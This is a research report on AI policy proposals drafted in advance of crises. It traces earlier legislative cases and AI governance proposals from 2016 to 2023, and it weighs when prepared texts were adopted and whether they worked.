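# Drafting AI policy proposals before a crisis: what was ready, what was adopted and what failed under scrutiny

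## What a shelf-ready proposal is and how it is meant to work

A shelf-ready proposal is a policy written in advance, in enough detail that officials could adopt it with little further drafting. Think tanks, advocacy groups, academics and civil servants write such proposals in many fields, usually when few lawmakers want them. They expect that an accident, a scandal or an election will one day make lawmakers want to act, and that a finished text will then have a large advantage over proposals that still have to be written.

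In AI policy, the practice developed around frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Researchers were proposing rules for advanced AI before most legislatures had discussed it. Attention then rose sharply in 2023, after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT, and again after the AI incidents of July 2026. Each rise was a salience spike, a sudden increase in public and political attention that can occur with or without actual harm. A policy window is a short period when a problem has attention and lawmakers are also willing to act on it, so a salience spike can pass without opening one.

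### Why lawmakers take what already exists

The best-known statement of the strategy is in the economist Milton Friedman's preface to the 1982 edition of *Capitalism and Freedom*. Friedman wrote that only a crisis, "actual or perceived", produces real change, and that when one comes, "the actions that are taken depend on the ideas that are lying around". He therefore saw his circle's job as developing alternatives to existing policy and keeping them available "until the politically impossible becomes politically inevitable". *Milton Friedman on the import of crises* (2023), a blog post that reprints the passage, opposes Friedman's aim of freer markets and refers readers to the writer Naomi Klein on how crises have helped to spread such policies. Friedman and these critics more or less agree on the mechanism, which can work for bad ideas as well as good ones.

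Friedman asserted this without explaining it. Part of the explanation is that policymakers have little attention to give. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016), in *Multiple streams analysis*, write that policymakers take only a fraction of possible problems seriously, and often turn to a different one before anybody can consider options from scratch. The kind of attention an issue gets matters too. Signé (2026), in *From agenda setting to policy adoption*, cites research by Schiff which found that public discussion of AI on social media shaped what the US Congress attended to, but only when people were discussing AI's economic side, not its ethics.

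Drafting is slow. The US Senate's Office of the Legislative Counsel, whose lawyers put senators' ideas into statutory form, explains part of the reason in *Responsibilities of the Legislative Drafter*. Most proposals deal with matters that earlier laws already cover, so a drafter has to fit the new measure to them without causing effects Congress did not intend, while staying within the Constitution. The office adds that the work is getting harder as federal law covers more subjects and becomes more technical.

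According to *The Origins of Legislation* (Sitaraman, 2015), members of Congress decide on drafts more than they write them, and they lack the time and staff to engage thoroughly with the most complex subjects. Sitaraman, a law professor and former Senate counsel, cites a survey in which congressional staff estimated that 34% of first drafts come from outside groups and policy experts and another 25% from the White House and federal agencies. These figures are staff impressions, and they cover legislation in general, not just bills written in a crisis. If they are roughly right, Congress often starts with a draft written elsewhere.

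The argument for drafting early is that attention will probably fade before a new text is ready and lawmakers have few people to write one, so they tend to take what exists. Sitaraman describes a partial counterexample. In the autumn of 2012, an outbreak of fungal meningitis killed 32 people who had received drugs from a single compounding pharmacy (one that mixes its own medicines). Staff from both parties on the Senate health committee spent the spring of 2013 writing a bill. They posted a draft online for comment in April, senators introduced it in May, and by September the two chambers had negotiated a revised version, which became law that November. So Congress can start writing after a disaster and still finish. But the subject was narrow, and the staff had earlier work to draw on, since Congress had legislated on compounding in 1997 and senators had circulated a reform draft in 2007.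 The case for drafting early seems strongest where the subject is broad, technical and not already covered by legislation.

The political scientist John Kingdon built observations like these into a theory in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), a study of the US federal government. He described three "streams" that run largely independently of one another. In the first, problems gain and lose attention. In the second, specialists circulate and revise possible solutions, often for years, until enough people find them workable and acceptable, a process Kingdon called softening. In the third, elections, shifts in the national mood and pressure from interest groups change what politicians are willing to do. Major change becomes possible during a policy window, the short time when a recognised problem, an available solution and a favourable political moment coincide. The people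 who invest in joining a solution to a problem, whom Kingdon called "policy entrepreneurs", have to prepare early, because by the time the window opens "it is too late to develop a new proposal from scratch", a line Cairney (2018) quotes in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*.

It is less clear how far the theory can be relied on. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis count more than 30,000 citations of Kingdon's book, but only 334 of the 3,459 articles they gathered that cited the framework between 2014 and 2022 applied it. They also report a standing complaint that scholars use its terms loosely and fail to measure them. The framework offers a good vocabulary for describing how a law came about, but it is rather weak evidence that preparation works, since a researcher who already knows that a law passed can nearly always find a window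 and an entrepreneur.

Signé reports Birkland's conclusion that crises and accidents do not automatically open policy windows. Much depends on whether the public already cares about the field, whether the cause and the harm are clear, and whether organised groups are ready to mobilise. Cairney cites Howlett's work on Canada, which found that elections were the most frequent source of windows, so a group that prepares only for catastrophe may miss more common opportunities.

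### Four instruments

Most shelf-ready proposals on frontier models use one or more of four instruments.

Licensing requires a developer to get a government's permission before training or releasing certain models. The work may not go ahead until the developer convinces an agency that it should.

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). The threshold determines which developers a law covers, but not what they have to do.

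A reporting requirement is a duty to tell a government about training runs, computing clusters, test results or incidents. On its own, it gives officials information but no power to stop anything.

An evaluation mandate is a duty to test a model for dangerous capabilities or behaviour, or to let others test it. Some versions require only the test, while others also make the model's release depend on the result.

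### Degrees of readiness

"Shelf-ready" covers a wide range, and people who say that a proposal "already exists" can mean very different things by it.

The least developed kind of proposal is a named idea, such as "red lines" for AI. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026), a paper from the London foreign-policy institute Chatham House, recommends that governments agree in advance which AI risks are unacceptable and write those limits into "off-the-shelf" treaty frameworks for use in a crisis. Crossing a line would trigger agreed procedures, such as reporting threats that involve AI-enabled design of biological weapons. The paper argues that governments could then respond to a crisis without first agreeing on a comprehensive treaty. The name "red lines" makes the idea easy to recall under pressure, but by itself it does not settle where the lines are, who decides whether one has been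 crossed, or what happens to a government that ignores a violation.

A policy memo recommends what officials should do. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group concerned with risks from advanced AI, published one in April 2023 called *Policymaking in the Pause*. It made seven recommendations, including mandatory outside audits, controls on access to computing power and new national agencies for AI. A legislator who agreed with all seven would still have had to define which models were covered, choose the agency, set the penalties and find funding.

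An analysis of legal authority examines whether the government could carry out a proposal under existing law, which memos often fail to address. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation, published such an analysis for frontier models in 2024. It covered several statutes, including the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. This work matters because a president who already has the authority does not need to wait for Congress. It cannot settle whether using the power would be wise, or whether a court would accept its interpretation of the law.

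Full statutory text sets out the definitions, duties, exemptions and penalties. It is called a model bill when people outside the legislature write it for lawmakers to introduce. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, released one in April 2024 that would have set up a licensing system for advanced AI. Once the text is written, the remaining questions are mostly political: who will introduce the bill, which committees will claim it, and what its supporters will concede to win votes.

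The most developed form of shelf-ready proposal is a text with sponsors and briefed staff. California's SB 1047 was at this stage when state senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024. Outside groups, including the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, formally sponsored the bill and worked to pass it. The legislature's votes and the governor's signature were still uncertain, and the governor vetoed the bill in September.

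In *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, the blogger gabsherm argues that AI safety advocates have mostly made the wrong kind of preparation. On this view, they have written proposals but lack the standing to get them heard. That standing comes from years of contact with the legislative staff who do the drafting, and from proposals that those staff have already read and that are short enough to anchor a negotiation. Industry has far more of it, with over 3,500 registered federal AI lobbyists by gabsherm's count. The argument fits Kingdon's view that a solution has to pass through many hands before anyone adopts it. But gabsherm concedes that the decisive relationships were inside government in all three of the historical cases the argument relies on, which come from terrorism, finance and cybersecurity, so the cases are better evidence for preparation by officials than by advocacy groups.

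The most useful degree of readiness may depend on the stage a proposal has reached. Signé describes later versions of Kingdon's theory that split the policy window in two. In the first part, a problem and a possible solution come together on the agenda, and in Øvald's version this produces only a commitment to act. In the second part, another round of bargaining decides whether anything passes, and in what form. A named idea may be enough for the first part, and a long bill might even get in the way, because every clause gives somebody a reason to object. In the second part, people with drafted text have something to bargain over.

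### Three questions to ask of a proposal

This report covers whether each proposal existed before its issue drew attention, whether it was adopted, and whether it worked. For proposals that never took effect, it covers whether they survived close reading.

Dates usually show whether a proposal existed before a crisis, provided that one also checks what form it took, since a slogan from 2019 is not a bill from 2019. An early date does not show influence, however, because lawmakers may have written their own text without seeing the earlier proposal. Matching language is better evidence. Sitaraman cites an education bill that Senator Al Franken introduced in May 2013, which appears almost word for word in the Democrats' much larger education bill of the same year. Where the wording differs, the evidence that an earlier proposal shaped a law is the similarity of the ideas and the recollections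 of participants, and advocates have an interest in overstating their influence.

For Signé, adoption succeeds when governments select an idea over its competitors and make it public policy, and what happens afterwards is a separate subject with its own large literature on the gap between policies and their results. An adopted proposal is not necessarily sound, partly because of how proposals are chosen. Cairney and Zahariadis list the tests that a solution must pass among specialists and politicians in Kingdon's account: whether it would work if implemented, whether it fits the specialists' values, whether its cost is tolerable, whether the public would accept it and whether elected officials are likely to be receptive. Only the first test concerns whether the policy does its job, and at that stage the answer is a forecast. The shortage of time that favours a prepared text also leaves less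 time to check it.

A government can also adopt a policy too vague to succeed or fail. Cairney's example is "prevention" policy in the United Kingdom, where ministers enthusiastically backed a shift from reactive public services to earlier intervention in people's lives, with little discussion of how to deliver it. An advocate could count that as a success even though it would be hard to find the policy in operation.

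Failure to pass is an equally poor guide to quality. The 2007 draft on compounding pharmacies failed after heavy industry lobbying, which shows that the industry was strong, not whether the draft was good. Close reading by lawyers, engineers and opponents is the best available test of a proposal that has never taken effect. They can find a definition that covers the wrong companies or a duty that nobody knows how to carry out, but they can only guess how developers would have behaved under the rule.

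## Plans drafted before earlier crises, 2001 to 2022

People who argue for drafting early usually cite American history. gabsherm argues that existing proposals largely determined what Congress passed in three cases: the surveillance law that followed the September 11 attacks, the 2008 bank rescue and the 2022 cyber-incident law. The dates and documents partly support this account, but they contradict one of its main details about 2008.

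### The USA PATRIOT Act

President George W. Bush signed the USA PATRIOT Act on 26 October 2001, 45 days after the 11 September attacks. The House had passed the final text by 357 votes to 66 and the Senate by 98 to 1. gabsherm describes the act's core as surveillance proposals that had lacked enough political will to pass, and at least three of its better-known powers fit that description.

After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, the Clinton administration asked Congress to make roving wiretaps, which follow a suspect from one phone to another, easier to obtain. Congress left this change out of its 1996 antiterrorism law, loosened the rule for criminal cases in 1998, and extended roving wiretaps to foreign-intelligence investigations in 2001. In 2000 the administration proposed extending the rules on recording the numbers a phone dials to internet traffic. A 1999 bill on methamphetamine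 would have let police search a property and tell the owner later.

That last power had little to do with terrorism, and neither did most of its later use. In the 2008 fiscal year, federal investigators requested 763 delayed-notice searches, of which three concerned terrorism and about two-thirds concerned drugs. Congress made this power permanent from the start, although it set many of the act's other surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005 unless renewed.

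The speed also reduced Congress's own scrutiny of the act. The House Judiciary Committee had approved a more limited bill by 36 votes to 0, but on the day of the first floor vote House leaders replaced it with a text close to the Senate's. The act also widened the government's power to demand business records, a power the National Security Agency later relied on to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. Congress ended that programme in 2015, two years after the public learned of it. The act is probably the best of the three examples of old proposals passing quickly, but it is poor evidence that such proposals deserve to pass.

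### The bank rescue of 2008

The Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP) was a $700 billion fund that Congress created in October 2008 to stabilise the financial system. An account by gabsherm merges two documents written five months apart when it says that TARP's terms came largely from a three-page proposal the Treasury had drafted months before the crisis.

The earlier plan was a memo. In February 2008 Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson asked his staff to work out emergency options with the Federal Reserve, according to *Bank Capital, Phase 1*, by three of his former officials (Jester, Nason and Norton, 2018). Neel Kashkari and Phillip Swagel wrote up the results as the "Break the Glass" Bank Recapitalization Plan. The journalist Andrew Ross Sorkin describes a ten-page document that the Treasury presented to Fed chairman Ben Bernanke on 15 April, in an excerpt reposted by the blog alfredkewl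 (2013).

Swagel (2009) recalls that the memo went through more than a dozen versions and set out four options: buying bad mortgage assets from banks, insuring those assets, buying stakes in the banks, or refinancing risky mortgages into government-backed loans. Its drafters had a fund of about $500 billion in mind but had not written a bill, and the Treasury did not send one to Congress. Treasury officials thought approval was unimaginable while the economy was still growing. Jester and colleagues add that the officials also feared a refusal might bring on the collapse they wanted to prevent.

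The three-page text dates from September. In Frontline's *Michele Davis*, an April 2009 interview, the Treasury's former head of public affairs recalls that on Sunday 14 September, as the investment bank Lehman Brothers was about to file for bankruptcy, Paulson told staff to retrieve the summer's contingency plans and prepare emergency legislation. Paulson and Bernanke met congressional leaders on the 18th. Swagel says the Treasury sent its text on the 20th, but Jester and colleagues give the 18th. So the Treasury had its options ready months ahead, but it seems to have written the statutory language in under a week.

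That language was sparse even for an outline. It let the Treasury secretary buy mortgage-related assets on whatever terms the secretary chose, and section 8 barred any court or agency from reviewing the decisions. Senator Christopher Dodd complained to PBS that no one had called before it arrived. Davis says the leaders had asked for an outline so that Congress could fill in the rest, and that people who had missed the meeting took it for a final demand. Swagel concedes that the sparseness was a communications mistake.

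Congress answered with a 110-page alternative, according to lcbackerblog (2008). The House rejected the bill on 29 September, the S&P 500 share index fell almost 9% that day, and an amended version became law on 3 October. Congress added a special inspector general, its own oversight panel and limits on executive pay, but kept the size of the fund and the broad power to buy assets. In that sense the short text anchored the negotiation, as gabsherm says.

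The Treasury then dropped the policy it had asked for. Paulson had preferred buying assets because he disliked government ownership of banks, and Swagel believes that a request to buy bank shares would have won no votes from House Republicans. But the assets included more than 20,000 mortgage securities, and advisers told the Treasury that even small test auctions would have to wait until December. Banks were failing too quickly to wait that long. Money spent on shares could also support more lending, between $8 and $12 for each dollar of new capital by Jester and colleagues' estimate. On 13 October, ten days after the law passed, Paulson told the heads of nine large banks that the government would invest in them. He cancelled the auctions in November. The Congressional Oversight Panel (2009) found that TARP had still not bought any troubled assets from banks by August 2009.

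The switch was legal because the final act also let the Treasury buy any other financial instrument if the secretary, after consulting the Fed chairman, judged the purchase necessary for financial stability. Jester and colleagues write that they had doubted the purchase plan from the start and therefore wanted broad authority.

I infer that the memo was useful mainly for its list of options. Officials had already debated buying stakes in banks that spring, so they had an alternative when their first choice proved too slow. They still needed a new design, because staff had been working on a scheme to match private investment and private investors had withdrawn. By Swagel's account, the replacement terms took four days to write. This flexibility weakened democratic control, because members of Congress voted for a fund to buy mortgage assets and got one that bought shares in banks and later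 supported car makers.

Another law from the same summer is a clearer example of the strategy, because officials had spent years on the proposal before a crisis led Congress to pass it. The administration had long wanted Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-sponsored mortgage companies, to have a stronger regulator with the power to take them over. In the Miller Center's *Financial Crisis of 2008 Oral History*, Paulson recalls that the House passed a bill in 2007, but that Congress granted the powers only once the companies were close to collapse. Paulson announced an expanded request on 13 July 2008, and it became law on 30 July. The regulator took control of both companies on 7 September, although Swagel says nobody had expected to use the new power so soon.

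Much of the government's other preparation suited a different kind of crisis. Paulson had warned the president in July 2006 that a financial crisis was overdue, and officials spent months on scenarios. They never focused on the markets for short-term borrowing between financial firms, or on money market funds, where much of the damage occurred in the panic of 2008. Paulson did not mention mortgages to the president. He still thought the planning was worth doing because it taught the agencies to work together.

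*The Legal Authorities Framing the Government's Response* (Alvarez, Baxter and Hoyt, 2018), written by lawyers who served the Fed and the Treasury during the crisis, describes a similar mismatch in the law. Congress had built most emergency powers around runs on ordinary banks. Until October 2008, the only tool for other financial firms was a Fed lending power last used in the Great Depression, when it produced about $1.5 million in loans, including one to a vegetable farmer. The lawyers conclude that emergency tools work better and cost less if they exist before a crisis, but that the law must also be broad enough to fit a crisis nobody foresaw.

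Some preparation avoids this problem because it does not depend on the cause of the crisis. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York's *Doomsday Book* (2006) was a collection of template legal documents and background memos for emergencies. The bank's lawyers kept it on paper and on CD-ROM in case they lost power or their network. Such templates can save hours, but they are much less ambitious than anything that would need a vote in Congress.

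### The Cyberspace Solarium Commission

Congress set up the Cyberspace Solarium Commission in 2018 to propose a national strategy for cyber defence, and put sitting members of Congress on it. Its March 2020 report made more than 80 recommendations, and its staff drafted legislation for many of them. Nine months later, investigators revealed that hackers had entered US government agencies through an update to SolarWinds network software.

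In March 2022 Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, which requires operators of critical infrastructure to report incidents covered by the law within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. The commission had recommended a national reporting law before the breach, but it is harder to say how much the breach contributed to the law's passage. The law passed fifteen months after the breach, and in the meantime a ransomware attack shut down Colonial Pipeline, a major fuel supplier to the US East Coast, which showed the need for reporting at least as vividly. The reporting duties could not take effect until the responsible agency issued detailed regulations. These were due in October 2025, but the agency postponed them to May 2026.

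The commission's biggest success came from excellent preparation for a routine opportunity rather than for a crisis. About 25 of its recommendations, including a new post of National Cyber Director, went into the annual defence bill for 2021. Members of the commission had used their own positions in Congress to attach them to the bill, which passes nearly every year. Both chambers had approved the agreed text by 11 December 2020, two days before news of the SolarWinds breach came out.

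gabsherm reports that roughly 80% of the recommendations were carried out over the following five years. That figure needs some care. The commission's successor project reached about 80% in 2024 by adding recommendations that it rated as nearly implemented to those fully in place, which were a little under half. In 2025 it cut the fully implemented share to about a third, because some earlier gains had lapsed.

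### The pandemic that Britain had planned for

An influenza pandemic topped the UK government's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the pandemic that came was caused by a coronavirus that people without symptoms could spread. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) argue that the UK's response was ineffective because its plans had not anticipated such a virus. That explanation is too simple, since the UK also had trouble with testing, supplies and late decisions. But planning for the wrong scenarios is a real problem, and not only in the UK. Mengesha and colleagues note that 12 of the 15 scenarios the US government used for national emergency planning involved terrorism, which skewed the list of capabilities it then tried to build.

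The UK also had a bill ready. Officials had drafted a Pandemic Influenza Bill after a large planning exercise in 2016, and it became the basis of the Coronavirus Act 2020. Ministers introduced the act on 19 March, and it became law on 25 March. Judged only by adoption, this was one of the clearest successes of drafting in advance.

The act had mixed results. It helped where the type of virus hardly mattered, for example by letting regulators register retired nurses quickly and letting courts hold more hearings by video. Ministers imposed the lockdown through regulations under a 1984 public health law instead. The act also gave police new powers over potentially infectious people. When the Crown Prosecution Service reviewed the first 44 charges under the act that May, it found that all of them were wrong, often because police had confused the act with the lockdown regulations. Parliament had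 debated the act for a few days, which was unlikely to be long enough to catch that sort of problem.

### When a crisis leads to lasting change

Chatham House draws lessons for AI from three crises with different outcomes, which is more useful than a list of successes. The three are the financial crisis, COVID-19 and WannaCry, a ransomware attack that infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day in May 2017. An independent researcher halted the attack that evening by registering a web domain, but it still cost England's health service £92 million. The UK then centralised its handling of cyber crises. Little changed internationally, because no international body had jurisdiction or a prepared procedure.

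Chatham House concludes from these cases that crises mostly speed up existing institutions and procedures, and seldom create new ones. It expects lasting change where the problem is undeniable, the harm falls on all major powers alike, people accept the relevant experts' authority, and some means of coordination is already in place. It says the financial crisis met these conditions, while COVID-19 had the scale and urgency but was accompanied by disputes over its origins, distrust of experts and a weak World Health Organization.

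These are reasonable hypotheses, but they come from the same three cases they explain, and participants' memories of 2008 do not fit them very well. Chatham House counts a clear understanding of how financial trouble spreads among the reasons for success, yet Paulson's planners had overlooked the markets through which much of it spread. Chatham House also stresses that the harm was shared, but David McCormick, the Treasury official responsible for international affairs, told the Miller Center that European governments at first treated the crisis as an American problem that had reached them. The sense of a common problem came later. Governments that had plans and took part in the negotiations made the financial rules that followed, and Chatham House itself points out that poorer countries had little say, though the crisis hurt them too.

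### Copied bills and missing failures

gabsherm chose the three American cases because each ended in legislation, so they cannot show how often prepared proposals fail. As gabsherm concedes, they also come from inside government.

State legislatures provide better evidence about outsiders. In 2019 USA Today, the Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity used software to compare state bills with model bills. They found that at least 10,000 bills over eight years were copied almost entirely from models, and that more than 2,100 of those became law. Outsiders therefore regularly get their own wording enacted without a crisis. About one copied bill in five passed, but without the rate for similar bills that legislators wrote themselves, it is unclear whether having a finished text raised the odds.

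Copying is also not evidence that a bill's content is good. The Asbestos Transparency Act, one of the model bills the reporters traced, made it harder for people exposed to asbestos to win compensation, although its name suggests that it protects them. Companies facing such claims had backed it.

The political scientist Alexander Hertel-Fernandez studied which state legislators relied on model bills from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a group where conservative lawmakers and companies agree on bills. Legislators with less staff, time and experience relied on the models more, which fits the explanation that short-staffed lawmakers take what already exists. But many legislators belong to the council, so its success reflects years of personal contact as well as finished drafts.

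## AI proposals on file before lawmakers paid attention, 2016 to April 2023

When OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, several serious proposals for governing AI already existed, and two of them included legal text. In its first version, neither text placed any duty on developers for training or releasing a very capable general-purpose model. The proposals closest to later rules for frontier models were two law review articles and a research paper, and these left most of the legal drafting to others.

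### Approval by an agency

The most detailed early design came from Scherer, a lawyer in private practice. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Scherer, 2016) proposed an Artificial Intelligence Development Act, under which a new agency would certify AI systems as safe. Scherer had posted a first version of the paper in May 2015.

Certification would be voluntary, and the incentive to apply would come from liability law. Someone injured by a certified system would have to prove that a company had been negligent in designing, making or operating it. The companies that developed or sold an uncertified system would be strictly liable, meaning they would have to pay even if they had taken every care, and the victim could collect the whole sum from any one of them. To obtain certification, a developer would run safety tests under the agency's rules and submit the results and the complete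 source code. The agency would then run its own tests against published standards covering matters such as the risk of physical harm and the means of keeping the system under human control.

Scherer preferred liability to a ban because a ban might stifle innovation, and because AI research seemed hard to police in advance. The research needed little physical infrastructure, and dozens of people in different places could share a project. Frontier models now require huge clusters of specialised chips to train, and compute thresholds only make sense because of that requirement. Liability also deters a company only up to the amount it can pay, and Scherer accepted that a stricter regime, like the one for new drugs, might be necessary if AI posed a catastrophic risk.

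Scherer's scheme was an unusually thorough policy memo on the scale of readiness. He did not write statutory text, and he offered the scheme as the start of a conversation. He left the definition of AI, which would determine whom the law covered, for the agency to write and the legislature to ratify.

In *An FDA for Algorithms*, Tutt (2016) argued that companies should need an agency's approval before selling certain algorithms, as they need the approval of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling a new medicine. Tutt, a Justice Department lawyer writing in a personal capacity, posted the paper in March 2016 and published it in a law journal the following year. The proposal was licensing in the strict sense, although a developer would need permission only to sell or distribute a system, not to train it.

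Tutt sketched a scale for deciding which algorithms deserved scrutiny, from fixed sets of instructions (Type 0) to systems that can improve themselves (Type 4), and gave sample standards for approval. A self-driving car would have to show, with 95% statistical confidence, that it had fewer than 1.13 fatal accidents per 100 million miles, a figure based on American roads in 2012. Even a car that never had a fatal accident would need to drive about 265 million miles to pass. If fatal accidents happen independently at a rate *r* per mile, the chance of seeing none in *m* miles is *e*^(−*rm*), which falls to 5% when *rm* is about 3. Tutt expected the agency to work out suitable studies with each applicant.

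Standards like this also need a benchmark for acceptable harm. Accident statistics supply one for driving, and employment law supplies one for hiring, another of Tutt's examples. No comparable benchmark exists for a general-purpose model that millions of people use for different things.

Tutt left open whether a commission or a single director should run the agency and how independent it should be, so the proposal falls somewhere between a named idea and a policy memo. The name lasted better than the details, and it came up again after interest in AI surged. *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"*, from the free-market think tank R Street Institute, noted that some policymakers were floating the idea again and argued against it.

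Tutt argued mainly from the history of drug regulation. In 1938, Congress authorised the FDA to review drugs before sale, after an untested medicine containing a poisonous antifreeze chemical killed more than 100 people, many of them children. It tightened the rules on clinical trials after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children worldwide. Tutt wanted Congress to create a regulator for algorithms before anything comparable happened. This history supports his proposal, but it also suggests that Congress seldom acts before a disaster.

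### Information for governments

In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, Whittlestone and Clark (2021) proposed that governments measure AI continually, much as they track inflation or road traffic. Jess Whittlestone worked at a Cambridge research centre on existential risk, and Jack Clark had co-founded the AI company Anthropic. They wanted officials to test deployed systems for bias and other faults, follow progress on research benchmarks, record cases of harm, and estimate how much computing power different projects used. They drew partly on the example of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which in 2019 had evaluated more than a hundred facial recognition systems and found that their performance differed significantly between demographic groups.

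The plan contained no reporting requirement. Whittlestone and Clark said that governments should not seek more information from a company than an ordinary customer could get, and suggested estimating training compute from published papers. This method could work only while companies published enough detail. OpenAI's March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 gave no figure for training compute. Five years after Whittlestone and Clark's paper, *The Closing Window* (2026) calls for mandatory reporting of capabilities, incidents and hardware stockpiles, on the grounds that a developer could otherwise train and release a catastrophically dangerous model without officials knowing it existed.

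Whittlestone and Clark suggested pilot projects but supplied no bill or budget, so theirs was also a policy memo. They predicted that without better monitoring, AI products would surprise policymakers and lead to "hurried, imprecise, and uninformed lawmaking". People usually make a similar argument for drafting proposals in advance, but Whittlestone and Clark proposed a different remedy. They wanted governments to have staff who already understood the technology, whatever rules they later had to write.

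### Legal text written for other problems

Congress set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in 2018, and the commission worked in much the same way as the Cyberspace Solarium Commission. NSCAI's *First Quarter Recommendations* (2020) already had an appendix of legislative language. Its final report of 1 March 2021 also came with suggested bill text and a summary of its funding recommendations (Federal Budget IQ, 2021).

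The commission mainly wanted the United States to win a technological competition, so it mostly proposed spending. NSCAI's *Accelerating AI Innovation* (2021), the detailed plan for one chapter of the final report, recommended a National AI Research Resource that would give researchers and students access to computing power and data. The commissioners feared that only large technology companies and elite universities could still afford cutting-edge work. They asked for $30 million a year to start. They also listed testing and risk assessment among the priorities for federal research, but the plan would only have funded research on such tests and would not have required companies to run them.

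The research resource had nearly every advantage a prepared proposal can have. Stanford HAI's *National Research Cloud* describes a campaign for it throughout 2020 by the institute, 22 computer science universities and lawmakers from both parties. On 1 January 2021 Congress used the annual defence act to create a task force to plan the resource. The task force finished in January 2023, weeks after ChatGPT appeared, and its final report included a draft bill, according to HPCwire.

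More than three years later, Congress had still not passed a law establishing the resource, despite a finished text, a modest cost and a surge of public attention. A committee reported a U.S. Senate bill (2024) to establish it on 17 December 2024, about two weeks before that Congress ended. Senators introduced another on 29 April 2026, and Policy Soup's *S. 4441 (119th) Legislative Design* (2026) lists it as referred to committee. The National Science Foundation has run a pilot since January 2024.

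The European Commission's draft AI Act of April 2021 was further along than any of these proposals and belongs at the top of the scale of readiness, because it was a full text with a sponsor. It had 85 articles and nine annexes, according to Inside Global Tech's *European Commission Proposes New Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2021). Because the Commission is the body that formally proposes EU laws, the text went straight to the European Parliament and the member states.

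The draft sorted AI systems by their intended purpose. It required providers of high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants, to assess the systems before sale, usually without outside review, and to report serious incidents to the authorities afterwards. But it contained no rules for general-purpose models, which have no single intended purpose.

The member states' governments, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, first made the AI Act's omission of general-purpose systems explicit. The Council's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), a compromise text that Slovenia drafted during its rotating presidency, added an article exempting the release of a general-purpose system from all of the act's requirements. Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021) quotes the definition, which covered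 systems for tasks such as question answering and translation and would probably have included ChatGPT. The exemption did not cover a general-purpose system used in combination with a high-risk application.

France took over the Council presidency in 2022 and changed direction. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, French EU Council Presidency defines requirements for general purpose systems* reports that member states discussed the French text on 17 May. The Council adopted its common position on 6 December 2022 (Council of the EU press release, 2022), six days after ChatGPT's release. Under that position, some duties for high-risk systems would also apply to general-purpose systems that might become part of a high-risk system, once the Commission had decided how to apply them.

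European governments were drafting rules for general-purpose AI before attention to the subject surged. But they saw the danger in particular uses and paid little attention to what a model could do by itself. The draft AI Act had no compute threshold until the 2023 negotiations.

### Twelve ideas in April 2023

Luke Muehlhauser worked at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded much of the work on risks from advanced AI, and sat on Anthropic's board. After the surge of interest in AI, many people were asking Muehlhauser for policy ideas, and the result was a list, published on 17 April 2023 as a personal view. Muehlhauser (2023), in *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy*, suggested that the United States should:

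1. control exports of frontier models, and restrict some access to them through software interfaces;
2. require security features on cutting-edge chips, for example to verify compliance with rules or shut the chips down remotely;
3. track those chips, and require a licence to assemble large clusters of them;
4. track the development of frontier models, and require a licence for it;
5. require especially strict information security for frontier models, including during training;
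6. require safety testing and evaluation, some of it by an independent auditor;
7. fund particular kinds of research on aligning AI with human intentions, understanding its inner workings and evaluating it;
8. fund research on defensive information security;
9. create a narrow exception to antitrust law so that developers can cooperate on safety and security;
10. require reports of certain AI incidents, many of which a regulator could keep confidential;
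11. clarify developers' liability for concrete harms;
12. create ways to shut down large clusters and training runs quickly.

All four instruments appear here, and several of the ideas depend on one another. Muehlhauser thought that without the third idea, developers could use undeclared clusters to escape other controls, and that the security rules in the fifth would be hard to implement without the fourth.

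Muehlhauser acknowledged that none of the ideas had received enough scrutiny and that many could turn out to do harm. As far as Muehlhauser knew, none was detailed enough to implement immediately, although experts had begun drafting details for most of them. The economist Tyler Cowen reprinted the list in *Ideas for regulating AI safety* (2023), a post on the blog Marginal Revolution, and objected that the chip features looked like a plan for total surveillance of computing. Cowen also could not tell how strict some of the other rules were meant to be, or who would decide. Most of the twelve were "named ideas" in the readiness terms used earlier.

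The proposals were not new, and Muehlhauser, who had commented on a draft of Scherer's article years before, did not claim they were. The reading list *AI policy ideas* includes related collections of proposals from 2020 and 2021. Muehlhauser left out a national research cloud, the American proposal with the most complete paperwork, because he personally expected it to be unhelpful. He guessed that it would speed up AI research and enable more people to train dangerous models.

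Muehlhauser also recalled writing, about two years earlier, that it was "difficult to know" which policy goals would clearly improve the odds of a good outcome from transformative AI. This is one person's view, but Muehlhauser was unusually well placed to hear about good proposals. It suggests that drafts were scarce partly because lawmakers lacked interest and partly because, in 2021, some of the people most worried about advanced AI did not yet know what they wanted governments to do.

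### When each instrument was first drafted

| Instrument | Version published before ChatGPT | What was still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing | Tutt, 2016: agency approval before the sale of certain algorithms | Statutory text, and any licence for training |
| Compute threshold | None that applied to training | Nearly everything |
| Reporting requirement | European Commission, 2021: incident reports for high-risk systems | Reports on training runs and computing clusters |
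| Evaluation mandate | European Commission, 2021: assessment of high-risk systems before sale | Tests of a general-purpose model's dangerous capabilities |

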